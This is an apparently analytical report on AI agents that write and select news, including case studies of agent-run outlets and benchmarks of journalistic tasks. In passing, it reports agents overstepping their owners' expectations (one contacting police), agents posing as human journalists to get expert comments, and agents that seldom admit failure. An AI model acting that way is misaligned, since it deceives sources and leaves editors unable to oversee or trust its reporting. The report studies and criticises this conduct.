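Alaska News publishes some 20 hyperlocal items a day, on subjects such as a new summer sales tax rate in Juneau and a man ticketed for killing a bull moose out of season. An agent called Walter, after the American newsreader Walter Cronkite, generates much of the coverage and has published thousands of articles since its launch earlier in 2026, according to Marketplace's *Behind the screens* (2026). Redazione Zero's ban on crime reporting would probably exclude the moose story.

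This output shows that a machine does much of the writing, but not who chose the subjects or whether anyone read the articles before publication. Nathaniel Herz, executive editor of the weekly Anchorage Press, tried to learn more by interviewing Walter. But a language model generates its answers in the same way as its articles, so it could describe a review that never happens or leave out one that does. A record of who opened and approved each story would be more useful.

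It is even harder to tell how SignalNews works, although a reporter examined one of its sites from outside in *AI-powered websites summarize, repost local journalism in Harrisonburg and beyond* (Hagi, 2026). The network grew from about 25 sites to 182 while she was looking into it. The articles on its Harrisonburg site were AI-generated summaries of stories by human reporters, with links to the originals. SignalNews misreported a local newspaper story about the town council of Bridgewater, Virginia, unanimously authorising the purchase of four police vehicles. It placed the purchase in Harrisonburg and called Bridgewater "an entity involved in local services".

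The error in that sentence suggests that nobody who knew the area reviewed it. The contact page had an unfilled placeholder instead of an address for corrections. The sites carry the copyright of XPR Media, a Florida content distribution company. Its marketing manager told Hagi that the teams behind the two overlap, and that SignalNews is meant to deliver local news and community information, and later to include contributions from schools, universities and journalists.

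SignalNews may need less human involvement in each story than any other outlet here, but it also makes fewer decisions. A reporter at another newsroom had already found the Bridgewater vote and judged it to be news. The software only had to choose among stories that other newsrooms had already selected and restate them correctly.

### Agents that offered themselves to editors

In the autumn of 2026 several newsrooms received pitches from AI agents looking for work as journalists. These agents seemed more autonomous than a site such as Redazione Zero, because no news organisation had set them a task. *WIRED* investigated three of them in October, and Primera Hora's *Las AI están buscando trabajo* summarises the findings.

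One agent, called Sam Ellis, had an identifiable owner. Marc Hamaker, an employee of the software company Adobe, had built it as a personal experiment. The agent asked the Philadelphia Police Department for information for a story. When Hamaker discovered some of what it had been doing, he temporarily took it offline to adjust its controls.

The other two used the names Jayden and Zack Addy. Jayden offered to cover sport, and Zack Addy claimed to have earned about 700 dollars from writing and research. Both ran on iLands, a platform for creating agents that can carry out tasks and earn money. *WIRED* could not identify who had created them or establish whether anyone had told them to look for work. Because someone may have done so, they are poor evidence that an agent can decide on its own to become a journalist.

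The platform's design could also explain why agents email editors, even without a hidden instruction. In KALW's *An AI agent pitched our newsroom a story* (2026), the technology reporter NeEddra James looked into Driel, another iLands agent, which had pitched a story to the San Francisco station's programme *Crosscurrents*. Agents on iLands need tokens, a kind of credit, to keep running, and those that run out become dormant. They can earn tokens by selling work, and they have their own email addresses. An agent that needs tokens and can send email may well contact editors even if no one had journalism in mind.

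Carl Brown, a software engineer whom James interviewed, said that the program prompts the language model for a next step, tries that step, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or runs out of tokens. In August many iLands agents had sent emails pleading for work. James found that faulty code had apparently signalled a token shortage that did not exist. Driel did not mention running out of tokens in the pitch, so the pitch may have had a different origin.

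The Media Copilot, a publication that covers AI in the media, received at least four job applications from AI agents and gave one of them an assignment, according to the Greek site Newmoney, which cites an article in Fast Company. The agent, Ash, had openly identified itself as an AI. An editor asked it for a 500-word guide to using Zapier, an automation service, in a newsroom. The article arrived within a day and was better than expected, though it needed checking, some corrections and changes to suit the publication's style. Ash had taken the initiative in getting the job, but the editor chose the subject and length and would decide whether to publish, so Ash had no more autonomy over the article than many freelancers have.

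### Does it matter that people set the limits?

The best argument that these systems act autonomously is that they make choices that the people in charge did not make and could not have predicted. When Salmeri gets up, he doesn't know what Redazione Zero will publish. His rules exclude some stories, but no person chooses among the rest. RuntimeWire's agents found scoops about start-ups that Merket had not known about. Hamaker learned only afterwards what Sam Ellis had done.

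Mission Local observed that an agent at The Dissent, an AI newsroom run by a man named Carrasco, would sometimes search online sources and conclude that nothing there was worth a story. This is a small example, but it shows the agent applying some minimum standard without asking Carrasco. Software that had to fill ten slots a day would publish the tenth-best item however poor it was.

But people decided almost everything that shaped those choices. Merket told Kahn that his editorial responsibility begins before an article exists, when he builds the system, sets its priorities and standards, and decides what it may publish automatically. James argued similarly on KALW that calling agents "rogue" is misleading because it draws attention away from the people who configure them and decide where to use them. On this view, Salmeri indirectly decides what goes on Redazione Zero's front page, and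 the software only carries out that decision.

However, if limits set by somebody else were enough to remove autonomy, hardly anyone on a newspaper's staff would have any. When a reporter covers the council, the newspaper assigns the beat, sets the length and the deadline, requires a second source and can drop the story. The reporters Breed studied learned house policy, and the wire editors Gieber studied largely took what the agencies sent. By the same reasoning, Mr Gates's choice of which dispatches to run would have belonged to his publisher, even though the publisher was not there when he made it.

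The agents' autonomy depends on how much choice their limits leave. If a site starts the day with 100 possible stories, its charter excludes 40 of them, and it will publish 10, the agents can still choose 10 stories from the remaining 60 in about 75 billion ways. The AP's earnings template, by contrast, left the program nothing to choose. But the number of possible selections measures only the room for choice, not editorial judgement, since a program that drew 10 stories at random would have the same number of options.

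A better version of the objection is that a human reporter can question the brief. At a paper that never covered the courts, a reporter could argue to the editor that a particular trial, perhaps of the mayor, was too important to leave out. Redazione Zero's agents can apply the ban, but only Salmeri can decide to make an exception, and he does not see the day's stories until they are published. The agents could therefore follow the rule perfectly and still produce a bad front page, which nobody would be in a position to notice before publication.

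This is a difference of degree, because many reporters have little influence over their briefs and some agents exceed what their owners expected. Hamaker changed Sam Ellis's controls after it approached the police. An editor might well have responded similarly to a new recruit who rang the police without telling the desk. But the recruit could have explained why the call was necessary, and might have changed the editor's mind about the rule.

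The objection is strongest when a person has made a decision about the particular story, as Merket did when he picked the Black Hat talk himself. His agents find other stories on their own, but they didn't choose this one. It seems reasonable to attribute a decision to the system when people have set only general rules and nobody has chosen or approved the individual case before publication. Redazione Zero's selection of stories is autonomous by that standard, but RuntimeWire's most famous selection is not.

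### How good is the evidence?

Nearly everything known about the inside of these newsrooms comes from the people who founded or run them, five of whom Kahn interviewed. Founders have reason to claim autonomy, which attracts attention and perhaps customers, and also to claim close supervision, which reassures readers and the subjects of stories. Merket advertised a mostly autonomous newsroom in May and later stressed to Kahn that he answers for every article. Both statements can be true, but an outsider can't learn from them how many stories he read before they appeared.

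Outlets can make their agents seem more independent by the way they present them. Carrasco gave The Dissent's agents human names and personalities, including a City Hall reporter who is meant to be sceptical without being snide. He told Mission Local that this was a way to draw in people who don't trust AI. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who runs the Computational Journalism Lab at Northwestern University, called giving technology human qualities a marketing ploy that makes people less critical. An agent's name and beat don't show whether the agent or a person made a decision. The Wire by Acutus went further and used agents that posed as human journalists to ask real experts for comments, according to a Model Republic investigation cited by Newmoney.

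Three outside checks have each covered only one article: *WIRED*'s criticism of the Black Hat story, Hagi's comparison of the police vehicle reports and The Media Copilot's trial of Ash. Nobody seems to have independently audited any of these newsrooms for accuracy.

Correction counts cannot replace an audit. RuntimeWire's three corrections in nearly 2,000 stories amount to a rate of about 0.15%. The site might be exceptionally accurate, or it might have few readers who notice and report errors. Diakopoulos told WIRED he was not yet sure that sites written by agents had much of an audience. An auditor would need to check a random sample of the stories against their sources, including stories nobody had complained about.

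### Who makes each decision?

The table shows who made each of the nine decisions for individual stories. "Agent" means that software made the choice within rules set by people. "Agent, then person" means that a person reviewed the choice before publication, and "unclear" means that the published accounts give too little detail to tell. RuntimeWire has two columns because its Black Hat story and its low-risk stories went through very different processes. The entries for Tucson Daily Brief cover its council reports, not the feed items it publishes automatically. The table omits Alaska News and SignalNews because too little is known about who does what there.

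| Decision | RuntimeWire: Black Hat story | RuntimeWire: low-risk stories | Redazione Zero | Daily News: automated editions | Tucson Daily Brief: council reports | Journal Métro: AI drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Person | Agent | Agent, except for banned topics | Agent | Agent, then person | Unclear |
| Sources | Person supplied the transcript; agent found the rest | Agent | Agent | Agent, within Citizen Portal's material | Mainly the meeting itself | Unclear |
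| Credibility | Agent | Agent | Agent | Unclear | Agent, then person | Agent, then person |
| Sufficiency of proof | Person | Agent | Agent, normally with two sources | Unclear | Agent, then person | Agent, then person |
| Framing | Agent, apparently | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent, then person | Agent, then person |
| Fairness and harm | Unclear | Agent, at least for legal risk | Agent, under the charter's bans | Unclear | Agent, then person | Agent, then person |
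| Release | Person, according to Arab48 | Agent | Agent | Agent, apparently | Person | Person |
| Prominence | Unclear | Unclear | Agent, apparently | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Correction | Person | Person | Person | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

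## How well do agents do journalistic tasks in controlled tests?

Agents do fairly well at finding public facts, summarising documents and turning supplied material into a readable article. Researchers know much less about whether agents can decide what to publish, because nearly every test starts with a subject that a person chose and stops before publication.

In a controlled test, each system does the same tasks under the same conditions, so the results can be compared in a way that those of RuntimeWire and Redazione Zero cannot. Stronger models have appeared since all of the tests described here, so the scores may understate what current agents can do. But repeating a test with a stronger model would not show how well it makes the decisions that the test leaves out.

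### Four architectures and fifty tasks

*Robo-Reporters* (Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of architectures. It tested a single agent, a fixed chain, a group of agents with separate roles, and an iterative loop. The last three were built with the ready-made software LangChain, CrewAI and AutoGPT, respectively. All four ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and had the same tools for searching the web and reading pages. In January 2026, each did the same 50 tasks once without human help, for a total of 200 runs.

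The test had five levels of ten tasks each. The agents had to check a claim, summarise a recent event, build a timeline, assess the credibility of sources, and look for hidden connections such as conflicts of interest. The researchers worked out the correct answers themselves. Software scored each output by its similarity to the correct answer and by the keywords it contained. This method can detect a missing name, but it would probably miss an error in how an article described the relationship between two correctly named people.

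| Architecture | Mean accuracy | Perfect scores | Mean time | Sources cited per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents with separate roles | 84.7% | 35 of 50 | 60 seconds | 2.5 |
| Fixed chain | 76.9% | 29 of 50 | 30 seconds | 3.0 |
| Single agent | 75.5% | 28 of 50 | 36 seconds | 4.2 |
| Iterative loop | 70.6% | 27 of 50 | 35 seconds | 3.5 |

The test did not establish that the multi-agent design is more accurate, although the paper's abstract recommends it for accuracy. If the four designs were equally accurate, differences at least this large would appear by chance in about 6.6% of such experiments (p = .066), which is above the researchers' 5% limit. The multi-agent design may still be better. Each agent attempted each task only once, so nobody knows how much its score would change on a second attempt.

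The published figures are also inconsistent. If 35 of the multi-agent system's answers scored 100% and its average was 84.7%, the other 15 answers averaged 49%. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, must then be at least 23 percentage points, but Kraishan and colleagues report 18.2. Their figures for the other three designs have the same problem. Recalculating the significance test from the published averages and standard deviations reproduces their results for time, but for accuracy it gives a p-value of about .02, which would count as significant. Using the smallest spread that the perfect scores allow gives a p-value of about .09, which would not. Newsrooms should not choose an architecture based on these accuracy scores until someone resolves the inconsistency from the raw data.

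The difference in speed is much clearer, since the multi-agent system took about twice as long as the others. The researchers also report that architecture explained 82% of the variation in the number of steps, but this is less impressive given that the chain was built to take exactly 15 steps.

The researchers counted a run as successful if it finished without a technical error, even if the agent returned a wrong timeline. All 200 runs succeeded by this measure. Accuracy was above 85% for every design on the simplest tasks. On the investigative tasks, it was 78% for the multi-agent system and 64% for the iterative loop. The multi-agent system typically spent a little over 80 seconds on each investigation. All the investigations relied on public web pages, and the researchers left out interviews and confidential sources.

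### Does leaving out a source resemble rejecting a story?

The single agent consulted an average of 15 sources per task and cited 4.2. Kraishan and colleagues call the 71.7% of sources it did not cite a rejection rate and compare it with the choices of Mr Gates, the wire editor in White's study. They could calculate this rate for only one of the four architectures, because the software behind the others kept no record of the sources consulted.

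The agent's choices only weakly resemble Mr Gates's, because he decided which stories his readers would see, while the agent already had its story and was choosing what to cite in it. A reporter who reads fifteen documents about the library lease and cites four has not rejected eleven stories. The agent never extracted the full text of 54.7% of its sources, so it passed over most of the uncited ones after seeing little more than a search result. It may have left out others because they repeated what it had already found, or used them without citing them. Mr Gates also wrote down his reasons, while a citation count doesn't show the agent's. An agent that cited four of fifteen sources at random would have almost the same rejection rate.

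The agent's preference for certain kinds of source is better evidence of selection. It cited 64% of high-authority sources, 42% of general news sources and 18% of personal blogs. This preference is sensible for many tasks, but it could lead an agent to ignore a resident's blog with the only account of a meeting. The figures for age are harder to interpret because the agent reportedly cited 55% of recent sources and 38% of older ones, but only 28% overall. The overall rate can't be lower than both unless many sources belonged to neither group or the researchers calculated the percentages on different bases.

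The agents rarely reported that they had been unable to do something. Depending on the architecture, they did so in 0 to 8% of outputs (at most four in 50), although 15 to 23 outputs in each set of 50 fell short of a perfect score. They expressed some uncertainty in 44 to 64% of outputs, so they were not uniformly overconfident. But an editor needs to know when an agent could not establish the central fact, and a hedge such as "reportedly" further down the story does not make that clear. Since every task had an answer, the experiment can't show how often an agent should have given up. To measure that, researchers would have to include questions that public sources cannot settle.

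### Writing from a journalist's material

*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NewsAgent, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. The researchers built it from BBC and AP articles published between 1 June and 14 July 2025. They split each article into short pieces, such as a quotation or a picture caption, and used GPT-4 to separate first-hand material about the event from historical background. Two people checked the results. The final set contains 6,237 of about 31,000 articles.

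The agent receives the headline, the publication date and all the first-hand material. It then searches a database for background from before that date, and can insert a piece it has found, remove one or stop. It can perform at most 20 operations. When it stops, a final step turns the selected pieces into an article.

If the library lease story were one of these tasks, the agent would be given the headline "Council leases library by a single vote", a description of the vote, and quotations from the council leader and the resident. It would only have to find the building's history. A journalist would already have noticed the story, interviewed people and chosen the angle. The agent would also not have to deal with a false document or an unreliable witness, because the database consists of text from two established news organisations.

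Chien and colleagues first compared the agents' choice of background with the journalist's. In the editing test, the journalist had also used 81% of the pieces GPT-4o chose (its precision), but GPT-4o kept only 21% of the journalist's pieces that were available to it (its recall). The F1 score combines the two measures for each article as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o's average F1 was 0.267, the highest of any model, while a simple program that inserted the top five search results scored 0.058.

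The agents' choices were therefore much closer to journalists' choices than the simple program's were, but still very different. Chien and colleagues point out that a different choice is not necessarily worse. Two reporters covering the same vote would also choose different background.

The researchers had GPT-4 judge quality by comparing pairs of finished articles on six criteria, including factual consistency, readability and journalistic style. Human-written articles did not have the highest win rate. Qwen3-32B, a freely available model, did particularly well on style and on conveying important information, partly because it added more background.

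This is weak evidence that the agents wrote better news. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on 72% of the pairs for which the annotators had a clear preference, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Chien and colleagues do not say whether the annotators were journalists. GPT-4 was also given only the two articles, not the material they were based on, so it could judge whether a statement sounded right but could not check it against evidence.

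One published example shows what such a judge may reward. When Liverpool signed the footballer Kirsty Maclean, the BBC reported that she had ten Scotland caps. Qwen3-32B wrote that she had "multiple caps" and added that the move "underscores her growing reputation". The model's version is smoother but less informative, and it includes unattributed praise that many editors would cut.

No agent ever removed a piece from a draft. Chien and colleagues see this as a sign of limited self-correction. That is plausible, but the agents also had little to remove, since each model inserted fewer than four pieces per article on average. In one setting, Gemma 3 searched more than 13 times per article but inserted only 1.3 pieces, so it left much of its research out of the draft. The five models in the benchmark date from July 2024 to April 2025, and newer ones may well use their searches better.

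### Newer models and human readers

Two studies from 2026 used newer models and asked people to rate the results without telling them where each came from. In *FieldGuide*, Hagar (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 38 documents from the Chicago Police Department. The agent did the same five tasks, from describing the collection to proposing reporting leads, under three conditions: with the original files, with a search tool that retrieved relevant passages, or with FieldGuide, a map of the collection arranged by topic.

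Hagar checked all 15 answers against the documents and found nine errors, none of which he classed as severe. In the most serious, an agent treated part of an ammunition purchase as the total and greatly understated the number of rounds. Another answer reconstructed a use-of-force incident correctly but didn't name the officer involved, although the question asked for the key people. The agent was a useful research assistant in this test, but a reporter would still have to check its work before publishing.

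The leads are more relevant to editorial judgement, because the agent had to suggest what to report. A journalist, a regular news consumer and Hagar each rated 15 leads from 1 to 5. Leads from the agent that had the original files averaged 3.6 for quality and 3.4 for newsworthiness, compared with 2.7 and 2.8 for FieldGuide. The search tool came last on both. FieldGuide used less than half as much text as the original files for this task, and Hagar suggests that reading selectively may cause an agent to miss the odd details that make a good lead. The result is tentative because there were only five leads per condition and the raters disagreed considerably, especially about newsworthiness. Their agreement was .22, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

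*Data Journalist Agent* (Lin, El and colleagues, 2026) tested Data2Story, a group of agents running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents were given the data behind 18 published pieces, from sources such as *The Economist* and the visual journalism site The Pudding, and chose the angle themselves. Fifty-three people recruited online each read one pair of articles, the agents' version and the human one. Thirty-nine preferred the agents' version, 13 preferred the human one, and one called it a tie. The agents' versions were rated 4.21 out of 7 on average, and the human ones 3.38.

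These readers were not journalists. Lin and colleagues say it would be hard to recruit professionals and recreate realistic editorial conditions at scale, and they leave this for later work. The agents' articles came with a tool that linked claims to code and sources. The ratings differed most on transparency, which the tool was built to improve. The tool may also have helped readers guess which articles the agents wrote, since newspapers rarely provide anything like it.

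The agents' articles covered about half of the claims in the human ones. That share may overstate how much the agents worked out for themselves, because 14 of their 18 articles cited the human article at least once. Some of the claims they missed came from reporting. In a piece on repair cafés, the journalist explained that manufacturers make products hard to mend by restricting access to parts and diagnostic tools. The agents could use the data to rank which objects people managed to repair, but they did not find that explanation.

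OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) is a more general benchmark that covers 44 occupations, including journalists and editors. Experts compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that models already matched or outdid people on much of the work of editors. But The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reported that on plain-text tasks across all occupations, Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%.

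Neither result is much evidence of how well an agent could run a newsroom. The tasks are self-contained, and the prompt supplies the context that an editor would normally have to find or remember. One of the benchmark's two task sets has only five tasks per occupation, so each task makes up a fifth of the result for editors in that set.

### Why the tests leave out interviews

Researchers have mostly avoided testing how well agents interview, because a fair test needs someone to interview. *JobBench* (2026) includes an unusually realistic assignment on lead in Connecticut's drinking water, in which the agent must produce a pitch for an editor, a data workbook and a log of at least 15 sources. But the agent is given a completed interview with an expert along with the other material, so it has to check what she said but doesn't have to persuade her to talk.

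In *LLMs as Science Journalists* (2026), a model asks five questions about each of 500 papers, and another model answers as the researcher. This can show whether the questions are varied and follow up on earlier answers, but not how an agent would handle a source who is frightened or lying, or who will speak only if the reporter leaves out a name.

Breaking news is also difficult to test, because a benchmark needs a known answer. The 100 journalism tasks in *Thomson* (2026) are limited to background and explanatory pieces, on the grounds that language models cannot be expected to generate breaking news. RuntimeWire's Black Hat story suggests that an agent can write breaking news once a person supplies the source.

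### Trials with journalists

Trials in working newsrooms are less controlled, but they show what journalists do with an agent's output. *Epstein Files Engine* (Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that *The New York Times* used to search some three million pages about the financier Jeffrey Epstein, which the US Department of Justice released in January 2026. The agent turned reporters' questions into database searches and returned reports with links to the documents.

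More than 100 journalists had asked the agent 4,500 questions by mid-June, and at least 20 of about 60 targeted reports contributed to published stories. These figures are good evidence that the agent was useful, but its accuracy is unknown because there was no comparison group and nobody counted the stories it missed. The newspaper told reporters to treat the agent as fallible, distrust its statistics, check every finding against the documents, and add their own reporting.

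The researchers measured the accuracy of one part of the system, which labelled duplicate pages so that reporters could focus on new material. In a sample of 400 pairs of pages, it found an estimated 86% of true duplicates, but only 28% of the pages it labelled were duplicates. That would mean about 450,000 pages were wrongly labelled, and the sample query in the paper excludes labelled pages. Some of the wrongly labelled pages were copies of a known page with different redactions, and a newly visible line may be what a reporter is looking for. The agent could therefore keep newsworthy pages from reporters even though nobody had asked it to judge what was news.

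Maltezos and colleagues invited more than thirty journalists to a trial of TeleFlash, the Telegram monitoring system from Helsinki, and eleven joined. Some took weeks to do so, partly because they were unfamiliar with Slack, the messaging service that delivered the reports. The researchers could see that people were opening the reports, but they received no comments through either a feedback channel or a survey. They later described the filtering and summaries as well received, but the pilot provided very little support for that claim.

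The interviewees had asked for help telling credible sources from unreliable ones, but TeleFlash could not provide it. The researchers also did not measure the accuracy of its reports. Their experiment shows more about how hard it is to get journalists to adopt a tool than about how well an agent can report.

### A planning exercise without people

The AI in Journalism Futures 2025 project gave agents a much longer task. *AI in Journalism Futures* (Caswell and Fang, 2024) had reported on an exercise to anticipate how AI might change the information ecosystem, which drew on written contributions from about 1,000 people and a two-day workshop with 60. The 2025 project repeated the steps in ChatGPT's agent mode, with 1,000 invented personalities and 20 simulated versions of real people. The agent ran their discussions, analysed the results and wrote the full report.

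People wrote the 12 prompts, with help from another model, and submitted them in order. They had also designed the original exercise, so the agent had a detailed plan to follow. But the agent organised the work within each stage itself, which is considerable autonomy over a long and complicated task.

The organisers acknowledge that the finished report contains some errors and invented material. No independent panel graded it blind against the human version. The simulated participants are another weakness, because their contributions are what a language model produces when asked to imagine a thousand people. A real publisher might have mentioned a problem that was not in any model's training data. The project is an impressive demonstration of how much work an agent can complete, but it did not test reporting, and none of its scenarios could be checked against a known answer.

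### Which of the nine decisions have researchers tested?

The table lists the nine decisions in the council story and the closest test of each. Several of these tests cover only a small part of the decision.

| Decision | Closest test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hagar's reporting leads | Finding stories outside a given set of documents |
| Sources | Robo-Reporters and NewsAgent | People, and records that are not online |
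| Credibility | Ten source-analysis tasks in Robo-Reporters | Witnesses, and judgement by human graders |
| Sufficiency of proof | Robo-Reporters' count of inability statements | Whether the agent should have held the story |
| Framing | Data2Story's choice of angle | An editor's view of whether the angle was fair |
| Fairness and harm | NewsAgent's score for objectivity | The right to reply, and harm to the people named |
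| Release | None | The whole decision |
| Prominence | None | The whole decision |
| Correction | None | The whole decision |

The best-tested abilities are finding sources and writing from them. The tests don't cover deciding whether to publish, because the researchers wanted an output from every run. They would have counted returning nothing as a failure, although it is sometimes the right decision in a newsroom.

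A test of whether agents can decide what to publish would need some assignments that should not lead to a story. Suppose 20 out of 100 lacked enough evidence. An agent that wrote all 100 articles would have a perfect completion rate but would publish 20 stories that a careful editor would have held. Researchers would have to count these mistakes and also any good stories the agent failed to write, because an agent that wrote nothing would avoid all 20 mistakes but lose the other 80 stories. They would also have to ask experienced editors beforehand which stories to hold, and the editors might disagree.

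## Where does agents' reporting go wrong, and what can they not reach?

Agents can invent quotations, misread documents, fail to mention doubts, carry an early mistake through to the final draft, and accept false material as true. Better models and checks may remove many of these errors. But agents work almost entirely from records and from what people choose to send them, so improving the model doesn't give it access to information that nobody wrote down.

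One way to separate limits of capability from limits of position is to imagine giving the same material to a model that never makes mistakes. Any errors it would avoid are due to limited capability, while any stories it would still miss are due to the agent's position. In the case of the library lease, such a model would notice that the minutes and the recording conflict on the vote, but it would not find out that the council leader and the developer had agreed the rent over dinner unless someone had mentioned it where the agent could look.

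The best-known errors in AI-produced news came from models answering prompts, not from agents. Agents run on the same kind of model and may make the same errors. But an agent may catch an error by checking its work, or make it worse by building on it, so a chatbot's error rate is a poor guide to an agent's.

### Invented quotations

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. When a reporter asks for somebody's exact words, the model may copy them or compose a sentence with a similar meaning, and the two look the same. The model predicts the quotation marks too, so they don't guarantee that anyone said the words between them.

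On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story that quoted Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, saying things he never said. After he pointed this out, the site took the story down and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised for what he called fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site removed the story two days after publication.

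In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Harrison Dupré describes how the reporter, Benj Edwards, explained the error. Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried an experimental tool, built on Claude Code, that was meant to extract passages word for word from his sources. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT to help him understand why, and in the process he got a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original. He said that he and his co-author had written the article themselves.

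The first tool may have been an agent, since Claude Code is one, but Edwards says the false quotations came from the ordinary chat that followed. A person then put them in the story without checking them against the source. The case is good evidence that a model can turn a quotation into a paraphrase without the user noticing, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how a news agent would have handled the same task.

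A newsroom can prevent this error without a better model. A few lines of ordinary code can search the source for every quoted sentence and stop the draft if one is missing. But the check will pass a real quotation that the draft attributes to the wrong speaker.

In December 2025, The Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast", which used AI to make each listener a programme with computer-generated hosts and chose the material from the listener's reading history (Michigan Public, *Is The Washington Post's new AI podcast a hallmark of the future?*, 2025). Less than 48 hours after the release, four people at the paper described errors to Tani (*Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, 2025). The errors included mispronunciations, invented or misattributed quotations, and sources' opinions presented as the paper's own position.

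The Post knew before release that the scripts were poor. Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*, reported that between 68% and 84% of scripts failed in three rounds of internal tests. Testers had to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, so these figures overstate the share with serious errors. But the internal review also concluded that further small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much, and the product team still recommended release. The Post defended the release as a normal test version of a new product.

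That remark about the prompt suggests the model was writing scripts to fixed instructions. Neither of Tani's articles describes a system that chose its own steps, so the podcasts are not evidence about agents either. They are still relevant to news agents because the task should have been fairly easy. The Post's journalists had already reported and edited the stories, and the model only had to restate them.

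Chris Moran of the Guardian has said that AI is very good at turning something well structured, such as an article, into something else. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), a summary of a conference in Oxford, gives his example of easy-read versions, which already have established rules. A chat between two hosts is a looser format. If a host repeats a critic's opinion without "she said", it becomes the host's opinion, and listeners will reasonably assume the host speaks for the paper.

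Personalised scripts also make errors harder to find, because a script made for one listener may never reach anyone who could recognise the mistake. When a newspaper prints a false quotation, thousands of readers can notice it, including the person misquoted.

### The broadcasters' study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, coordinated the research reported in its *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), and the BBC led it. Journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as a missing or wrong attribution, appeared in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

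The 45% is the share of answers with at least one significant issue, though people often cite it as the share that were false. If every major inaccuracy also counted as a significant issue, 25% of all answers had a significant issue but no major inaccuracy, which is more than half of the answers with issues. Results also varied widely between products. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 35% if all four gave equal numbers of answers.

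The EBU has a stake in these findings, since its members produce much of the news that assistants summarise and it wants regulators to act. It was still citing the figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, all four companies had had months to change their products. The study had also found some improvement on an earlier round by the BBC.

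The study tested public AI assistants, so it does not measure how often newsroom agents publish errors. A newsroom can restrict its agent to chosen sources and block weak drafts, which users of a public chatbot can't do. The study's list of faults is more useful to a newsroom than its percentages. The toolkit that BBC/EBU researchers published alongside the study has separate entries for invented sources or links, wrongly attributed news agency copy and an over-confident tone. An editor could test an agent for each of these faults.

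### How a misreading reaches the page

A model can misread a document when the meaning of one passage depends on another, such as a heading, a footnote or the unit at the top of a table. The risk is greater for agents because they often retrieve a few passages from a long file instead of reading all of it. In Hagar's experiment with Chicago police documents, an agent mistook part of an ammunition purchase for the total. Redazione Zero, a newsroom that agents run, had to publish a correction over a misinterpreted fact-check.

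SignalNews wrongly placed Bridgewater's police vehicles in Harrisonburg, the place its site was supposed to cover. The software may have treated any story on the Harrisonburg site as being about Harrisonburg. A better model would probably avoid this mistake, because the original story named Bridgewater.

Unstated uncertainty is harder to detect because the sentence may contain no error. A model can write a guess and an established fact in the same confident tone, and the agents in *Robo-Reporters* seldom reported a failure. Doubt can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. For example, "a resident claims that the leader's brother-in-law works for the developer" in the research notes could become "the leader's family link to the developer" in the draft.

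Errors spread in this way because each step uses the previous step's output as its source. Suppose a quotation passes through five steps, each with a 2% chance of altering it, and no later step corrects the change. The chance that the published quotation is wrong is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%. A model that made half as many mistakes would reduce this to about 5%. Comparing the final draft with the original recording would probably lower it further, because that check doesn't depend on the steps in between.

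The table sorts the main cases by the kind of system involved.

| Case | What produced the error | What it can tell a newsroom about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica's false quotations | A chat with ChatGPT, then a reporter who did not check | Models can paraphrase when the user needs exact words |
| The Washington Post's podcasts | A model writing scripts to a prompt, apparently | Rewriting edited articles can introduce errors |
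| The EBU and BBC study | Assistants answering questions | Which faults to test for, but not how common they are in agents |
| SignalNews's police vehicles | Automated summaries; how the system works is unclear | Software can misplace a story that a reporter got right |
| Chicago police documents | An agent, in an experiment | Agents can mistake a part for the whole |
| Redazione Zero's misinterpreted fact-check | A newsroom run by agents | Errors can get past separate verifiers |

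People make these errors too. The Reuters Institute's conference summary first attributed a quotation to the wrong speaker and now carries a correction. A fair comparison would need to measure how often people and agents make such errors in similar stories. Neither the Post's figures nor the AI-written stories that Business Insider had published under human editors by December 2025 are enough for that. According to Tani, there were fewer than a dozen of those stories, and one had a minor correction.

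### Sources that set out to deceive

A source can mislead an agent by planting false information, because an agent judges a document partly by features that a forger can copy, such as an official letterhead or a named spokesperson. Convincing fakes are becoming more common. Tai Nalon, founder of the Brazilian fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, told the Oxford conference that 16% of the 619 claims her team checked in 2025 involved AI-generated content, compared with 7% the year before. Fact-checkers choose suspicious claims to examine, so the share is probably much lower across everything an agent reads.

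The closest documented case of planted material deceived human editors. In August 2025 Business Insider learned that two first-person essays it had published under the name "Margaux Blanchard" appeared to be AI-generated. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that it removed them because it could not verify the writer's identity. An agent that applies the same rules to every submission gives a forger a further advantage, because the forger can keep changing a document until a version gets through, while a human editor would probably become suspicious after a few attempts.

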